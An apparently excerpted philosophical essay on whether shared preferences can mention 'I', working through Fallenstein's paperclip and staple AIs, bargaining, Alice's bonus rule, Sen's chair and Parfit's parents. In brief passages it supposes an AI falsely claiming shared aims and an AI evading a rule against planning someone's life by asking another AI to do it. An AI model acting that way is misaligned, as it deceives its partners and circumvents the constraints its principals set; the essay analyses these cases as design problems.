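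Radner proved in 1962 that this trap does not arise in certain problems with smooth, strictly convex loss functions, where the only person-by-person optimum is also the best overall. The hut game has two such optima, and neither crew can move from one to the other by changing only its own choice.

A working radio would solve the crews' problem. When the first crew says "we are going north", the second can believe it, because the first has nothing to gain by lying. But if Francis had announced where his army was marching, Charles would have been unwise to rely on it.

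### Agents who are unsure of each other

So far each crew has known what the other wants. Ngo doubts that agents can take this for granted, and in the discussion of his post he distinguishes sharing values from trusting each other. His example is citizens who all hate a dictator but can't act together to remove him. Wei Dai objects that real citizens don't share values in the relevant sense, because they are mostly selfish and each would prefer somebody else to take the risk. Ngo agrees that the example is imperfect, but claims that even if every citizen had the same selfless wish to end a dictatorship, it could survive for a while if they had bad enough expectations of one another. These selfless citizens would be in the same position as the crews that both go south.

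He then raises a different difficulty, which is that agents may have the same utility function, with nothing indexical in it, without being certain that they do. Other things being equal, each will then prefer to hold resources itself rather than give them to the other. This can recreate a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would do better if both cooperated.

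This can happen when two AIs each own a stock of wire and both want as many paperclips as possible, but neither knows the other's aims. Each could make 10 boxes of paperclips from its own wire, but the other's machines suit that wire better and could make 12. Each thinks it 80% likely that the other wants paperclips and 20% likely that it wants something worthless. If an AI hands over its wire, it expects 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 boxes from that wire. If the other AI keeps its own wire, the first expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 boxes from the other's wire.

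| | The other AI hands over its wire | The other AI keeps its wire |
|---|---|---|
| This AI hands over its wire | 9.6 + 12 = 21.6 | 9.6 + 8 = 17.6 |
| This AI keeps its wire | 10 + 12 = 22 | 10 + 8 = 18 |

Each AI expects 0.4 more boxes by keeping its wire than by handing it over, whatever the other does, assuming that the other's choice is no evidence of its aims. So both keep their wire and make 20 boxes between them, though an exchange would have produced 24 and each would have expected more from it. Handing over the wire is worthwhile only if an AI is more than five-sixths sure that the other shares its aims. If their machines were equally good, any doubt would be enough to make it keep its wire.

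Talking may not help, because an AI that secretly wanted staples would also claim to want paperclips.

The proof that a shared world-based preference rules out conflict still stands, because it assumes shared beliefs, which these two AIs lack. Each is certain of its own aims but unsure of the other's. Fallenstein's AIs can avoid the problem if each has read the other's program, but few agents can do that, so peace through a shared ranking is harder to achieve than the proof alone might suggest.

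Ngo answers that agents also need what he calls procedural values, such as honesty. He gives the example of honesty boxes in small towns, where customers leave money for unattended goods even though buyer and seller ultimately care about different things. Wei Dai thinks ordinary self-interest explains the honesty boxes well enough, because a thief would risk his reputation for a trivial gain.

If Ngo is right, it may be useful for preferences to refer to the agent who holds them. "I never lie" is an indexical preference, unlike "there should be as few lies as possible", which might sometimes lead an agent to tell a lie that prevents several others. A partner who never lies is easier to rely on than one who first works out whether a lie would reduce the total. A designer whose goal is purely about the world could still build agents that follow such a rule, but she would want the rule as a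 means to that goal.

### Whether a group has a direction

Agents with different rankings can still bargain and act together. In the comments on Fallenstein's post, Wei Dai asked whether such a group has a direction at all. A direction seems to require that the order of two options not depend on which other options are available, but in the standard procedures for cooperation between agents, it does depend on them.

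Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer, each wanting as many of its own product as possible, must divide ten units of matter. Plan X yields seven paperclips and three staples, and plan Y yields three paperclips and seven staples. If the paperclip maximizer can make five paperclips without a deal, leaving the other with nothing, it will reject Y, and they will settle on X. If the staple maximizer has that power instead, they will settle on Y, so the group's ranking of X and Y depends on a third option that neither takes.

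Erna, the polite dinner guest, had a similar pattern of choices, and a fuller description of the outcome made sense of it. Describing the outcome more fully looks less convincing here, because Erna cares whether she empties the basket, but neither maximizer cares who could have walked away.

Fallenstein's intuition was that a group could have a direction nonetheless. If the paperclip maximizer controls the universe, and both maximizers were nearly certain of this from the start, Fallenstein expects a universe full of paperclips. But suppose they begin with equal chances of control, in the following situation:

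- With probability 1/2 the paperclip maximizer has control, and the universe can support 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples.
- With probability 1/2 the staple maximizer has control, and the universe can support 10¹⁰ staples or 10²⁰ paperclips.

If each would make its own product, the paperclip maximizer expects 1/2 × 10¹⁰ = 5 × 10⁹ paperclips, and the staple maximizer expects the same number of staples. If each would make the other's product, each expects 5 × 10¹⁹ of its own, ten billion times as many. So if the paperclip maximizer turns out to have control, Fallenstein expects it to fill the universe with staples.

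By then the paperclip maximizer knows that it will get no paperclips in return. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the gains from cooperation, picks the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. It picks the exchange if it is applied before anyone knows who has control, but paperclips if it is applied afterwards, because staples would then leave the paperclip maximizer worse off than no deal. Fallenstein was replying to a LessWrong post that argued from this reversal that the rule can't be correct.

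Fallenstein compared the case to the counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicted that you would pay on tails. Someone who judges by the odds before the toss will pay. Likewise, the maximizers should apply the bargaining rule to their prior and keep to the result, because what the staple maximizer does if it has control depends on what the paperclip maximizer would do. Each needs good evidence about the other's policy. A paperclip maximizer that reconsiders once it is in control, counting only the paperclips it can still get, will break the bargain.

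Fallenstein was not sure that Nash's rule was the right one, but suggested that each member's bargaining power should correspond to a non-negative scaling factor. With the factors fixed, the group would maximise a weighted sum:

$$U_{\text{group}}(w) = \alpha \times \text{paperclips}(w) + \beta \times \text{staples}(w)$$

This is an ordinary world-based preference, so a group that follows it has a direction in Fallenstein's sense. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports the idea. If the members and the group all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, then the group must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Alex Mennen, another commenter, noted that some people reject the assumption that a group has to satisfy the axioms.

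If the factors α and β are equal, the paperclip maximizer makes staples, because 10²⁰ is more than 10¹⁰. It would make paperclips only if α were more than ten billion times β. Likewise, it would refuse the exchange only if it had started out more than ten billion times as likely as the other to have control.

The weighted sum therefore answers only part of Wei Dai's question. Once α and β are fixed, the group ranks any two worlds the same way whatever other options are available. But these weights come from bargaining power, which depends on what each member could have done without the others. Two groups with the same members and tastes can have different directions if power was divided differently when they made their bargain.

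## Alice's bonus for Bob: stating a preference without mentioning the chooser

One person's wishes, like a group's, can depend on an option that she turns down. In Fallenstein's example, Alice is a manager setting her team's bonuses. She has just decided to give Bob the same large bonus as last year when the head of another division emails to ask if she can recommend anyone for a new project. Bob would love the project and be perfect for it, but Alice needs him where he is, so she doesn't recommend him. She feels bad about this and raises his bonus. On reflection, she still thinks the larger bonus is right, simply because she could have recommended him and didn't. She would think so even if nobody found out about the email.

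Before the email, Alice could give Bob the same bonus or a larger one, and she chose the same one. The email added a third option, recommending him, which she rejected. Yet she now chooses the larger bonus. If C(S) stands for what she chooses from a set of options S, then

$$C(\{\text{same},\ \text{larger}\}) = \text{same}$$
$$C(\{\text{same},\ \text{larger},\ \text{recommend}\}) = \text{larger}$$

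No single ranking of the three options can produce both choices, because she would have to put "same" above "larger" for the first and below it for the second. She has broken a rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls property α, under which an agent who chooses something from a large set should also choose it from any smaller set that contains it.

Qiaochu Yuan suggested that Alice had merely learned from the email that another division had a use for Bob's talents, so she might now think he was worth more. People do sometimes learn things from the options they are offered. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss a guest who would accept tea at an acquaintance's house, but who would rather not go if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest learns from the offer of cocaine what sort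 of house it is. They contrast this with someone who always takes the second-largest piece of cake, to be polite. She takes the middle piece of three, but if the largest is missing, she takes the smallest. She switches because the middle piece is now the largest and it would be greedy to take it, not because she has learned anything about the cake.

Fallenstein intends Alice to be like the polite cake eater. Yuan proposed separating the two explanations by letting chance determine the options. Suppose Alice already knows about the project, and the company draws lots to decide which managers may recommend someone. She learns nothing about Bob's talents by winning the draw. If she raises his bonus when she wins the draw and keeps him, but not when she loses it, she cares about the option itself.

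### Four ways to replace "I"

Fallenstein allows Alice to care whether she could have recommended Bob. An outcome can include what people could have done, so "Bob got a larger bonus when Alice could have recommended him" and "Bob got a larger bonus when she couldn't have" are different outcomes, and Alice may rank them differently. But Fallenstein also asks her to imagine writing down her wishes for a powerful AI to carry out. She then has to decide who "I" is by filling in the blank in "Bob should get a larger bonus if ___ could have recommended him for a project he would love, and did not."

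Suppose an AI sets bonuses on Alice's behalf, and a recommendation from anyone would have gotten Bob the project. The table shows whether the AI gives Bob the larger bonus under each wording, depending on who could have recommended him but didn't.

| Who fills the blank | Only Alice had the chance | Only Alice's AI had it | Only another manager had it | Only a copy of the AI, at an outside recruitment agency, had it |
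|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever executes this | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alice | Yes | No | No | No |
| The company | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any agent running this algorithm | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The wording "whoever executes this" fails in the case Alice had in mind. She received the email and turned the request down, but the AI that sets the bonus never had a chance to recommend anyone, so Bob gets nothing extra. If she later gives the AI access to every inbox in the company, it will start to compensate Bob for chances the AI itself passed up. A second AI in the finance department, following the same formula with the same information, might disagree with Alice's AI about Bob's bonus, just as the AIs in Fallenstein's story disagreed about paperclips and staples.

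With "Alice" in the blank, the AI pays the bonus Alice herself would have paid, regardless of its own powers. Fallenstein points out that Alice then has to decide whether she really wants this. If the AI handles her email and quietly declines every request for Bob, he misses the same projects as before and gets no compensation, because Alice never had the chance to recommend him.

Fallenstein suggests "the company", which fixes this problem. The AI acts for the company, so it can't avoid the condition by declining requests on Alice's behalf. But Bob now also gets a larger bonus when a manager on another floor has passed him over, and Alice may not feel that she owes him anything for that.

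The phrase "any agent running this algorithm" adapts Yuan's proposal for the two AIs. It doesn't suit Alice because she isn't running the algorithm, so her own refusal no longer counts. A copy of the AI at an outside agency does count, although neither Alice nor her company had anything to do with it. The word "this" is also still indexical, as it was for the two monopolists.

Alice can find out which wording she means by thinking about cases where the two would lead to different results. Suppose she changes jobs the day after the email, and Dana takes over the team and sets the bonuses. If Alice hopes that Dana will raise Bob's bonus, she probably cares about what happened to Bob. She might drop the words "could have" and ask that he be compensated for missing the project, in which case he should also get the money if the client cancels it. If she thinks it is none of Dana's business, she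 may feel that she personally owes Bob something. That wish can also be about the world, because "Alice makes it up to Bob" is true or false whoever is asking. Fallenstein says only that Alice must work out which wording correctly translates her moral intuitions.

A preference about how an AI thinks needs the same care. Someone might not want an AI to plan her whole life in detail, even if the plan is good. Fallenstein thinks it would be dangerous to ban such preferences on the grounds that only results matter, since a strict ban might also forbid people to object when an AI runs conscious simulations of human beings.

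But she has to state which AIs should refrain. If she writes "whatever AI is executing this should not plan my life", her AI can obey by asking another AI to draw up the plan. Using names instead of indexicals, as in "Alice's AI should not plan Alice's life", leaves the same loophole. In Fallenstein's version, *all* AIs should refrain. This closes the loophole but gives her AI a reason to interfere with other people's AIs. The same difficulty will come up with moral constraints such as the one against killing.

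### The comfortable chair

The economist Amartya Sen, who devised the tea and cake examples, argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that preferences may depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. His best-known example is a guest at a garden party who sees one very comfortable chair. She would be delighted if the host insisted that she sit in it, but she won't take it herself. She ranks sitting there at the host's insistence first, sitting somewhere else second, and taking the best chair herself last.

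Sen calls the final arrangement of guests and chairs the "culmination outcome". The "comprehensive outcome" also includes how that arrangement came about. The guest's choices look inconsistent only if we describe them by culmination outcomes. Fallenstein can agree with this, since a world includes who does what, and "Alice took the comfortable chair" is a fact about the world just as "Alice is sitting in it" is.

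The disagreement begins when there is a second guest. Suppose Alice and Carol are both polite in Sen's way, and score each world 1 if the sentence at the top of the column is true and 0 if it is false:

| World | "I did not take it", for Alice | "I did not take it", for Carol | "Nobody took it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host puts Alice in the chair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice takes the chair | 0 | 1 | 0 |
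| Carol takes the chair | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Alice can replace "I did not take it" with "Alice did not take it" and behave as before, as long as she knows who she is. But if Carol adopted Alice's sentence, she would want Alice not to take the chair and would feel free to take it herself.

"Nobody took it" gives both guests the same ranking, but it changes what they want. Alice was content to let Carol have the chair, however Carol got it. Now she has a reason to stop Carol from taking it. Most people would think a guest who did this had misunderstood politeness, which is about managing your own conduct rather than other people's.

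So the guests can either keep their current preferences and have different rankings, or share a ranking and want something new. Sen doesn't need a shared ranking, because he is describing how reasonable people choose. Fallenstein needs one for the guests to count as steering in the same direction. For a garden party, Sen's description seems better to me than a rule about the total number of grabbed chairs, though a host who programs several robot waiters has reason to specify exactly which arrangement she wants.

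Sen also argues that the act of choosing matters because people may have to choose before they have finished judging. Alice may have to submit the bonuses on Friday without having decided between "Alice could have" and "the company could have". Fallenstein requires a direction to be complete, so that it ranks every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a less demanding rule, under which an agent may choose an option unless she prefers another to it. If Alice can't rank the old bonus against the larger one, but prefers both to giving Bob nothing, the rule permits her to choose either. Two AIs with the same unfinished ranking could then choose different bonuses without disagreeing.

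### If anything can go into an outcome

Alice's preferences no longer looked inconsistent once we described her options more fully. Fallenstein asks whether this makes consistency too easy to achieve. If Alice may always add another detail to the outcome, it is unclear whether decision theory constrains her at all.

The worry is easy to make exact. Take any pattern of choices, however erratic, and let C(S) be the option that the agent in fact picks from the set S. Include the set in the description of the outcome, and define

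$$U(x \text{ chosen from } S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x = C(S) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every choice the agent makes now maximises U, even if she picks her bonuses at random. The psychologist Amos Tversky, whom Baccelli and Mongin quote, warned in 1975 that unless we limit how we interpret outcomes, the theory becomes empty both as a description of people and as advice to them.

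The same trick works on two agents at once, so it could also undermine the ban on "I". Francis and Charles fought over Milan because each wanted it for himself. But a theorist could claim that they shared a world-based preference, namely that Francis should attack the city and Charles should defend it. This preference fits what both kings did and doesn't mention "I" or "me". The claim is implausible, because Francis would have been delighted to find the city undefended. But we can't refute it if we look only at what the kings did and allow an outcome to include anything.

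Fallenstein answers that Alice "can care about anything she damn well likes", but the theory still constrains her because there are many things she doesn't care about. Suppose she decides that only two things matter about Bob's bonus, its size and whether the company could have put him on the project. Then it can't matter whether the request came by email or by telephone. If she notices that she pays more after a telephone call, either she has made a mistake or she has left something out of her description of what matters. She can use the theory to check herself because she can ask herself which it is, while an outsider who sees only the payments would find it harder to tell.

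The parent with one car and two children shows how such a check works. If outcomes record only who gets the car, a coin toss can't be better than choosing a child. A parent who insists that it is will want to toss again after every toss, because once the coin lands, one child is certain to get the car, and another toss looks better than handing over the keys. If the outcome also records how the choice was made, the car could be worth 1 when the parent picks a child and 1.2 when a coin toss decides. The toss is then worth 1.2 before it happens and its result is worth 1.2 afterwards, so the parent has a reason to toss once and then stop.

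Fallenstein adds a test of whether the parent has put the right thing into the outcome. Instead of tossing a coin, the parent could ask the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which of them was better behaved. If the parent thinks each answer is equally likely, each child still has a 50% chance of getting the car, so a parent who cared only about those chances would be as happy with the teacher as with the coin.

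Few parents would be, so Fallenstein concludes that the parent never wanted the 50% chance itself, and that this chance isn't a property of the world that anyone could steer towards. The fact that the parent gave each child a probability of 50% is a property of the world, but asking the teacher would achieve that too. Perhaps the parent wants a procedure that doesn't judge the children. Whatever the parent wants has to be a feature of what happens, and under the theory the parent can't value a spread of probabilities for its own sake. Fallenstein's example of a suitable outcome begins "I threw a coin", but by Fallenstein's standard the "I" should be removed too. If the parent would be equally happy for a neighbour to toss the coin, "a coin toss decided" is enough.

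### Broome's limit

The philosopher John Broome wanted a limit that doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what she cares about. Mamou (2018) reconstructs his argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. In the example, Maurice would choose staying at home over going to Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. His preferences are circular, like those of the stamp collector who paid for every trade.

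Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward. He therefore splits "home" into two outcomes, and ranks them like this:

$$\text{home, when offered Rome} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{mountaineering} \succ \text{home, when offered mountaineering}$$

Maurice's preferences are no longer circular. But nobody can offer him a choice between the two kinds of staying at home, because each belongs to a different pair of options, so no choice of his could show that he doesn't rank them as he claims. Broome argues that if everybody may split outcomes this way, requiring preferences to be transitive no longer constrains what anyone does.

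Broome therefore proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If fear of looking like a coward is a good enough reason, Maurice may count staying at home as two different outcomes. If it isn't, staying at home is a single outcome and his preferences are circular. Broome also considers letting Maurice keep both outcomes but requiring him to be indifferent between them, which would also make his preferences circular.

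Under this proposal, the parent may distinguish between a car allotted by coin toss and one allotted by the parent, because fairness is a good reason to care about the difference. A parent who preferred tosses on Tuesdays would need a good reason to care about the day. Alice also has a plausible reason for her preference, since Bob lost something he would have valued and the company gained by keeping him.

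But Broome's proposal doesn't settle whether it may matter *who* passed Bob over. Sen's polite guest thinks "because I would be the one who took it" is a good reason not to take a chair. Someone who rejects such reasons will count Alice's taking the chair and Carol's taking it as the same outcome. The guest and the objector can both accept Broome's principle and still disagree, so we need a separate argument about which reasons are good.

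David Hume, in a passage that Mamou quotes, held that it is not against reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. A moderate Humean accepts this but insists that preferences be consistent with one another. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, argues that the need for such an argument makes her position unstable. Because she thinks reason permits any single preference, she can't tell Maurice that he has no good reason to distinguish two ways of staying at home. He can then treat them as different outcomes, so consistency places no constraint on his choices. Fallenstein's remark that Alice can care about anything puts Fallenstein close to the moderate Humean, and exposed to the same objection.

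The philosopher James Dreier tried to rescue the moderate Humean by asking what the agent actually prefers. Baccelli and Mongin report his objection that Broome's principle might excuse people for reasons they didn't have. Suppose Alice raised Bob's bonus because she misread a spreadsheet. The email would have given her a good reason, but it didn't affect her decision, so she just made a mistake. Dreier would distinguish two outcomes only if the agent actually has a preference between them, and he would find out by asking her. If Maurice never noticed the circle, or noticed it and didn't care about looking like a coward, his preferences are irrational. On the same grounds, we can dismiss the theory that Francis wanted Charles to defend Milan.

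This seems to me a better limit than Broome's for Alice's purposes, since she is trying to write down her wishes, not justify them. It can be hard to apply, though. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers staying at home when offered Rome to going mountaineering, and Mamou objects to this question. Mamou imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. Being offered home changes how she feels about Rome, but she may well prefer mountaineering to staying at home whatever else was on offer. She would then fail Dreier's test, even though her choices make as much sense as Maurice's. We would have to ask her about every outcome that might depend on the alternatives,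 including many that she could never choose between.

Mamou concludes that standard decision theory assumes a description contains everything relevant to the agent and provides no way to check this. That fits Alice's difficulty with "I" rather well. Her AI can use expected utility theory to work out what to do under any of the four wordings, but she can't use it to determine which wording describes what she wants.

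### Applying a reason everywhere it holds

Even a sincere reason can be a bad excuse if the agent applies it only where it helps. Baccelli and Mongin illustrate this with a famous problem from the economist Maurice Allais. An urn contains 100 numbered balls, and the prizes, in millions of old French francs, depend on which ball comes out:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
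| First choice: safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice: risky | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice: safer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice: risky | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. This combination violates expected utility theory. Within each choice, the two options pay the same on balls 12 to 100, so those balls shouldn't affect the decision, and the two choices are identical on the other eleven balls.

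Defenders of the theory sometimes reply that the zeros on ball 11 are different outcomes. Somebody who gets nothing in the first choice has thrown away a guaranteed 100 million and will regret it bitterly. In the second choice she would probably have got nothing anyway. If we write "0 with regret" in one row and "0 without regret" in the other, the eleven balls no longer match, and the violation disappears. Howard Raiffa considered this reply in 1968 and complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero".

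Baccelli and Mongin add that the reply is incomplete. Someone prone to regret should also feel it if she takes the safe option and one of balls 1 to 10 comes out, because she has missed 500 million. Once we include that regret, we can't tell which option she should take without knowing how strong each regret is. They also complain that this way of defending the axiom is trivial. The axiom is kept only because it no longer applies to the two choices, and it doesn't explain why anyone would make them. Similarly, once we distinguish a larger bonus with the email from a larger bonus without it, property α no longer rules out Alice's choices, but we still haven't explained why she pays more.

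Alice can do better by applying her reason to everyone it fits. If a missed project is a reason to raise Bob's bonus, it is also a reason to raise the bonus of any teammate the company held back in the same way. If she would do this only for Bob, she has some other reason besides the missed project.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests keeping the simple rule of maximising expected utility and constraining the utility function instead. He allows that this may be inconvenient for some applications, and Baccelli and Mongin think it would be quite impractical for regret. For bonuses it is fairly easy. Suppose Alice normally thinks that Bob should get 10,000, and 2,000 more if the company could have put him on a project he would love and did not. Let b be his bonus, and let r be 1 if that condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. She could then write

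$$U(w) = -\bigl(b - 10{,}000 - 2{,}000\,r\bigr)^2$$

The utility is highest when b is 10,000 and r is 0, or when b is 12,000 and r is 1. Any AI that knows the value of r will choose the same bonus, whether or not it could have recommended Bob itself. The formula also rules out some choices, because Alice has fixed it before anyone chooses. An AI that paid Bob 11,000 when it knew that r was 1 and had the money to pay more would not be following it. If Alice found that she didn't want to pay the extra 2,000 when the company had turned the project down at Bob's own request, she would know that r wasn't quite what she meant.

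## Two parents who each put their own child first

Any AI that knows the facts about Bob can follow Alice's rule for his bonus. It's harder to write such a rule for parents, because most people think parents should put their own children first, and different parents have different children. Parfit asked in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979) whether a morality with such obligations could frustrate its own aims, and argued at length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it could.

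Common-sense morality, as Parfit describes it, consists largely of special obligations to one's children, parents, friends, patients, clients and fellow citizens. These obligations are agent-relative, since "my child" refers to a different child for each parent. They also have limits. A mother shouldn't save her son from a bruise if she could save a stranger's life instead. But she should save him from a serious harm, even if she could save a stranger from a somewhat worse one.

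### Four days of pain or six

Parfit imagines two parents who can't communicate. Each can save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. Suppose, for example, Ruth has a son, Tom, and Omar has a daughter, Lena. Each child is about to catch two illnesses, one causing four days of pain and the other six. Each parent can prevent either the four-day illness in their own child or the six-day illness in the other's.

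| Ruth protects | Omar protects | Tom's days of pain | Lena's days of pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | Lena | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Tom | Tom | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Lena | Lena | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lena | Tom | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Ruth can spare her child Tom four days of pain by protecting him, whatever Omar does, and Omar can do the same for his child Lena. But each child suffers for six days if both parents put their own child first, and for only four if neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither parent is selfish.

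The same thing happens to people who act for others professionally. In Parfit's version of the original prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners get ten years each if both confess and two years each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets twelve years. If their lawyers make the decision and each puts his own client first, both clients confess and serve ten years instead of two.

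The problem remains even if a parent's duty is to care for the child in person. Omar can't do that for Ruth, but he can make it easier for her. Suppose each parent can either spend two hours with their own child or cover the other's shift, which gives the other parent three hours at home. Both get more time with their children if they cover each other's shifts than if they both stay home, but each gets two hours more by staying home, whatever the other does.

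### Why the parents' aims must differ

Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, each person's aims under the theory will be worse achieved than if nobody had followed it. Following a theory successfully means doing whichever available act best achieves the aims it gives you. The self-defeat is direct because successfully following the theory causes it. It is indirect when a person's motives cause the loss. For example, someone who always pursues her own happiness may end up less happy because she never makes a close friend. The parents' self-defeat is collective because neither Ruth nor Omar does worse by following the theory alone.

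A theory that gives everyone the same aims can't be self-defeating in this way. If Ruth and Omar both want as little pain as possible for the two children together, neither can improve on their best pair of choices by changing only his or her own. Both parents are therefore following the theory when they make those choices, so following it can't be certain to make things worse.

They might still do badly, as the rescue crews did when both went south. Parfit says that in such cases the theory fails to direct people towards the best outcome, but doesn't direct them away from it. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, defines self-defeat more broadly to include these cases, so by his definition a theory with common aims can be self-defeating.

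A common aim would work well in the parents' case. If Ruth protects Lena instead of Tom, the total falls by two days whatever Omar does, and the same is true if Omar protects Tom instead of Lena. Each parent would therefore protect the other's child without needing to communicate.

### A conflict in which both sides lose

Ruth and Omar resemble Fallenstein's two AIs. They share the formula "minimise the pain of my child", or

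$$V(w,a) = -(\text{days of pain that } a\text{'s child suffers in } w)$$

but they rank the two middle rows of the table in opposite orders, much as the AIs disagreed about paperclips and staples.

Unlike Parfit's parents, the AIs with ten units of matter would have done no better by making each other's product, since they would still have finished with five paperclips and five staples. They had a conflict of interest, but their shared formula wasn't collectively self-defeating. It would be if each AI's machines could turn a unit of matter into either one item of its own product or two of the other's. The AIs would still make five of each, though they could have had ten of each.

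Parfit's argument therefore covers fewer cases than Fallenstein's, but the objection is more serious where it applies. In the original paperclip case, only an outsider, such as a designer who wanted ten paperclips, had reason to regret the result. Ruth and Omar both have reason, by their own values, to regret theirs.

### Morality as a code for everyone

Parfit doesn't think every theory with this defect should be rejected. According to the self-interest theory of rationality, each person should do whatever is best for himself, and the prisoners do worse when both follow it. But the theory is about what is rational for an individual, and each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, compares the theory to an investment adviser who doesn't promise that her advice will still work if everybody takes it.

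Parfit thinks morality has to answer the question "How should we all act?" He points to Kant's view that people should do only what they could rationally will everyone to do, and to the view that a morality is what members of a society would rationally agree to live by. Neither Ruth nor Omar could rationally choose "everyone protects their own child" as a rule for them both, since Tom and Lena would each suffer two more days under it. So common-sense morality needs revising on either view.

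His first revision covers cases where everyone will comply. When a morality is directly collectively self-defeating, everyone should ideally do what better achieves each person's aims, so Ruth should protect Lena and Omar should protect Tom.

In larger groups, some people won't comply. Parfit's example is a village of poor fishermen who are emptying the sea to feed their children. Suppose there are 100 families, each of which catches 200 fish if nobody holds back. A fisherman who restricts his catch gives up 50 fish, but leaves enough in the sea for every family, including his own, to catch two more. If n fishermen hold back, each of their families gets

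$$200 - 50 + 2n$$

fish. If all of them do, each family gets 350. With 25, the families of those who hold back get 200, the same as if nobody had. With 26 they get 202, so 26 is the smallest number at which holding back together benefits those who do it. Parfit's second revision is that each fisherman ought to hold back if he believes that at least this many will do so.

Holding back is still a sacrifice, because each fisherman's family would have 48 more fish if he alone stopped. Parfit points out that a fisherman's love for his children won't make him hold back, so the revised morality has to require it.

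Parfit considers going further and giving everyone the aim of fulfilling all people's special obligations as well as possible. He finds this simpler and more appealing, but his argument can't establish it. Across all cases, most people's children would probably do better under such a morality, but some people's would do worse. Saying that the overall gain justifies their loss would assume that aims should be agent-neutral, which the argument was supposed to show. The argument counts against putting one's own child first only where every parent loses when they all do so. If Ruth could save either Tom from four days of pain or Lena from six, and Omar could do nothing for either child, it would give Ruth no reason to save Lena.

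### Promises and fishing limits

If Ruth and Omar can talk, they may not need to change their aims. Ruth can offer to protect Lena if Omar protects Tom. Even if she doesn't care about Lena, making this promise is the best thing she can do for Tom, because it reduces his pain from six days to four.

Once they have agreed, she could still spare Tom another four days by breaking her word. The agreement therefore works only if both parents keep their promises at their own child's expense and each knows that the other will. "I keep my promises" is an agent-relative aim, as is "I put my own child first." Together, these two aims give the parents the same result that one shared concern for both children could have given them.

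Parfit thinks this supports his revision. He argues that if common-sense morality requires parents who can talk to each other to promise not to favour their own children, then in a sense it already recommends the revised rule. This is less convincing for parents who can't talk. Ruth's promise was good for Tom because it got Omar to protect him, but if she protects Lena without talking to Omar, his choice stays the same and Tom suffers four more days.

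The fishermen can vote for a legal limit instead. If a fisherman who exceeds it must pay a fine worth 60 fish, obeying it leaves his own family 12 fish better off than exceeding it would. He can vote for the limit and obey it entirely for his children's sake.

Adams reports the philosopher Arthur Kuflik's argument that common-sense morality already requires much of this. It requires the fishermen to organise a limit if they can, and it condemns a man who lets his children benefit from other families' restraint while he keeps fishing freely. Parfit later agreed, so what he called a revision of ordinary morality may be a part of it that he had left out.

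Promises and fines don't help as much against Fallenstein's argument. An agreement spares Ruth and Omar the loss they shared, but Ruth would still most like both of them to protect Tom, and Omar would still most like both of them to protect his own child. The two AIs in the original ten-unit case had nothing to promise each other, because each extra paperclip meant one fewer staple.

### Whether self-defeat refutes a morality

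Other critics accept that a morality can be self-defeating but deny that this counts against it. Fullhart argues that such a theory can still be internally consistent, guide action and serve as a standard for criticism. He imagines the founder of a commune who proposes a plan under which each member does the best he can as an individual. A rival shows that everyone would do much better under a different plan. The founder replies that he never denied this, and that each member still ought to follow his plan. The audience is unimpressed, but Fullhart thinks the founder has contradicted neither himself nor the facts.

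A single person can be in the same position. In a case that Fullhart adapts, a Russian nobleman of 20 is a left-winger who knows that he will be a right-winger at 60. He can commit $50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes now, and will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes later. At each age, donating best satisfies his present preferences, so he donates twice, and the gifts cancel out. At both ages he would prefer making neither gift to making both. His gifts conflict because each serves what he wants at the time, much as the parents' choices conflict because each parent puts their own child first. Parfit holds that a theory on which people should satisfy their present preferences doesn't fail in its own terms in such cases, because it is only about what to do at each time.

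Adams doubts that morality differs from these theories in the way Parfit needs. Nobody expects everyone to obey a moral code perfectly, so he asks why it should matter that one code would have worse results than another if everyone did. If the worry is about which code to teach in schools, we need to know how real people would behave after learning each one, and we can't learn that from Parfit's definition.

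Adams also distinguishes aiming to do something from aiming at the outcome in which one does it. A doctor may give her present patient the best treatment she can, even though she then can't afford equipment that would help her future patients more. If her aim is simply to treat the patient in front of her well, she hasn't failed by her own standards.

That seems right about the doctor but less so about Ruth, because she cares how much pain Tom suffers as well as whether she did her duty by him. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit considers the defence that only avoiding wrongdoing matters. He answers that it also matters whether aims like hers are achieved, because morality is not "a set of pointless rules, intended merely to test our obedience".

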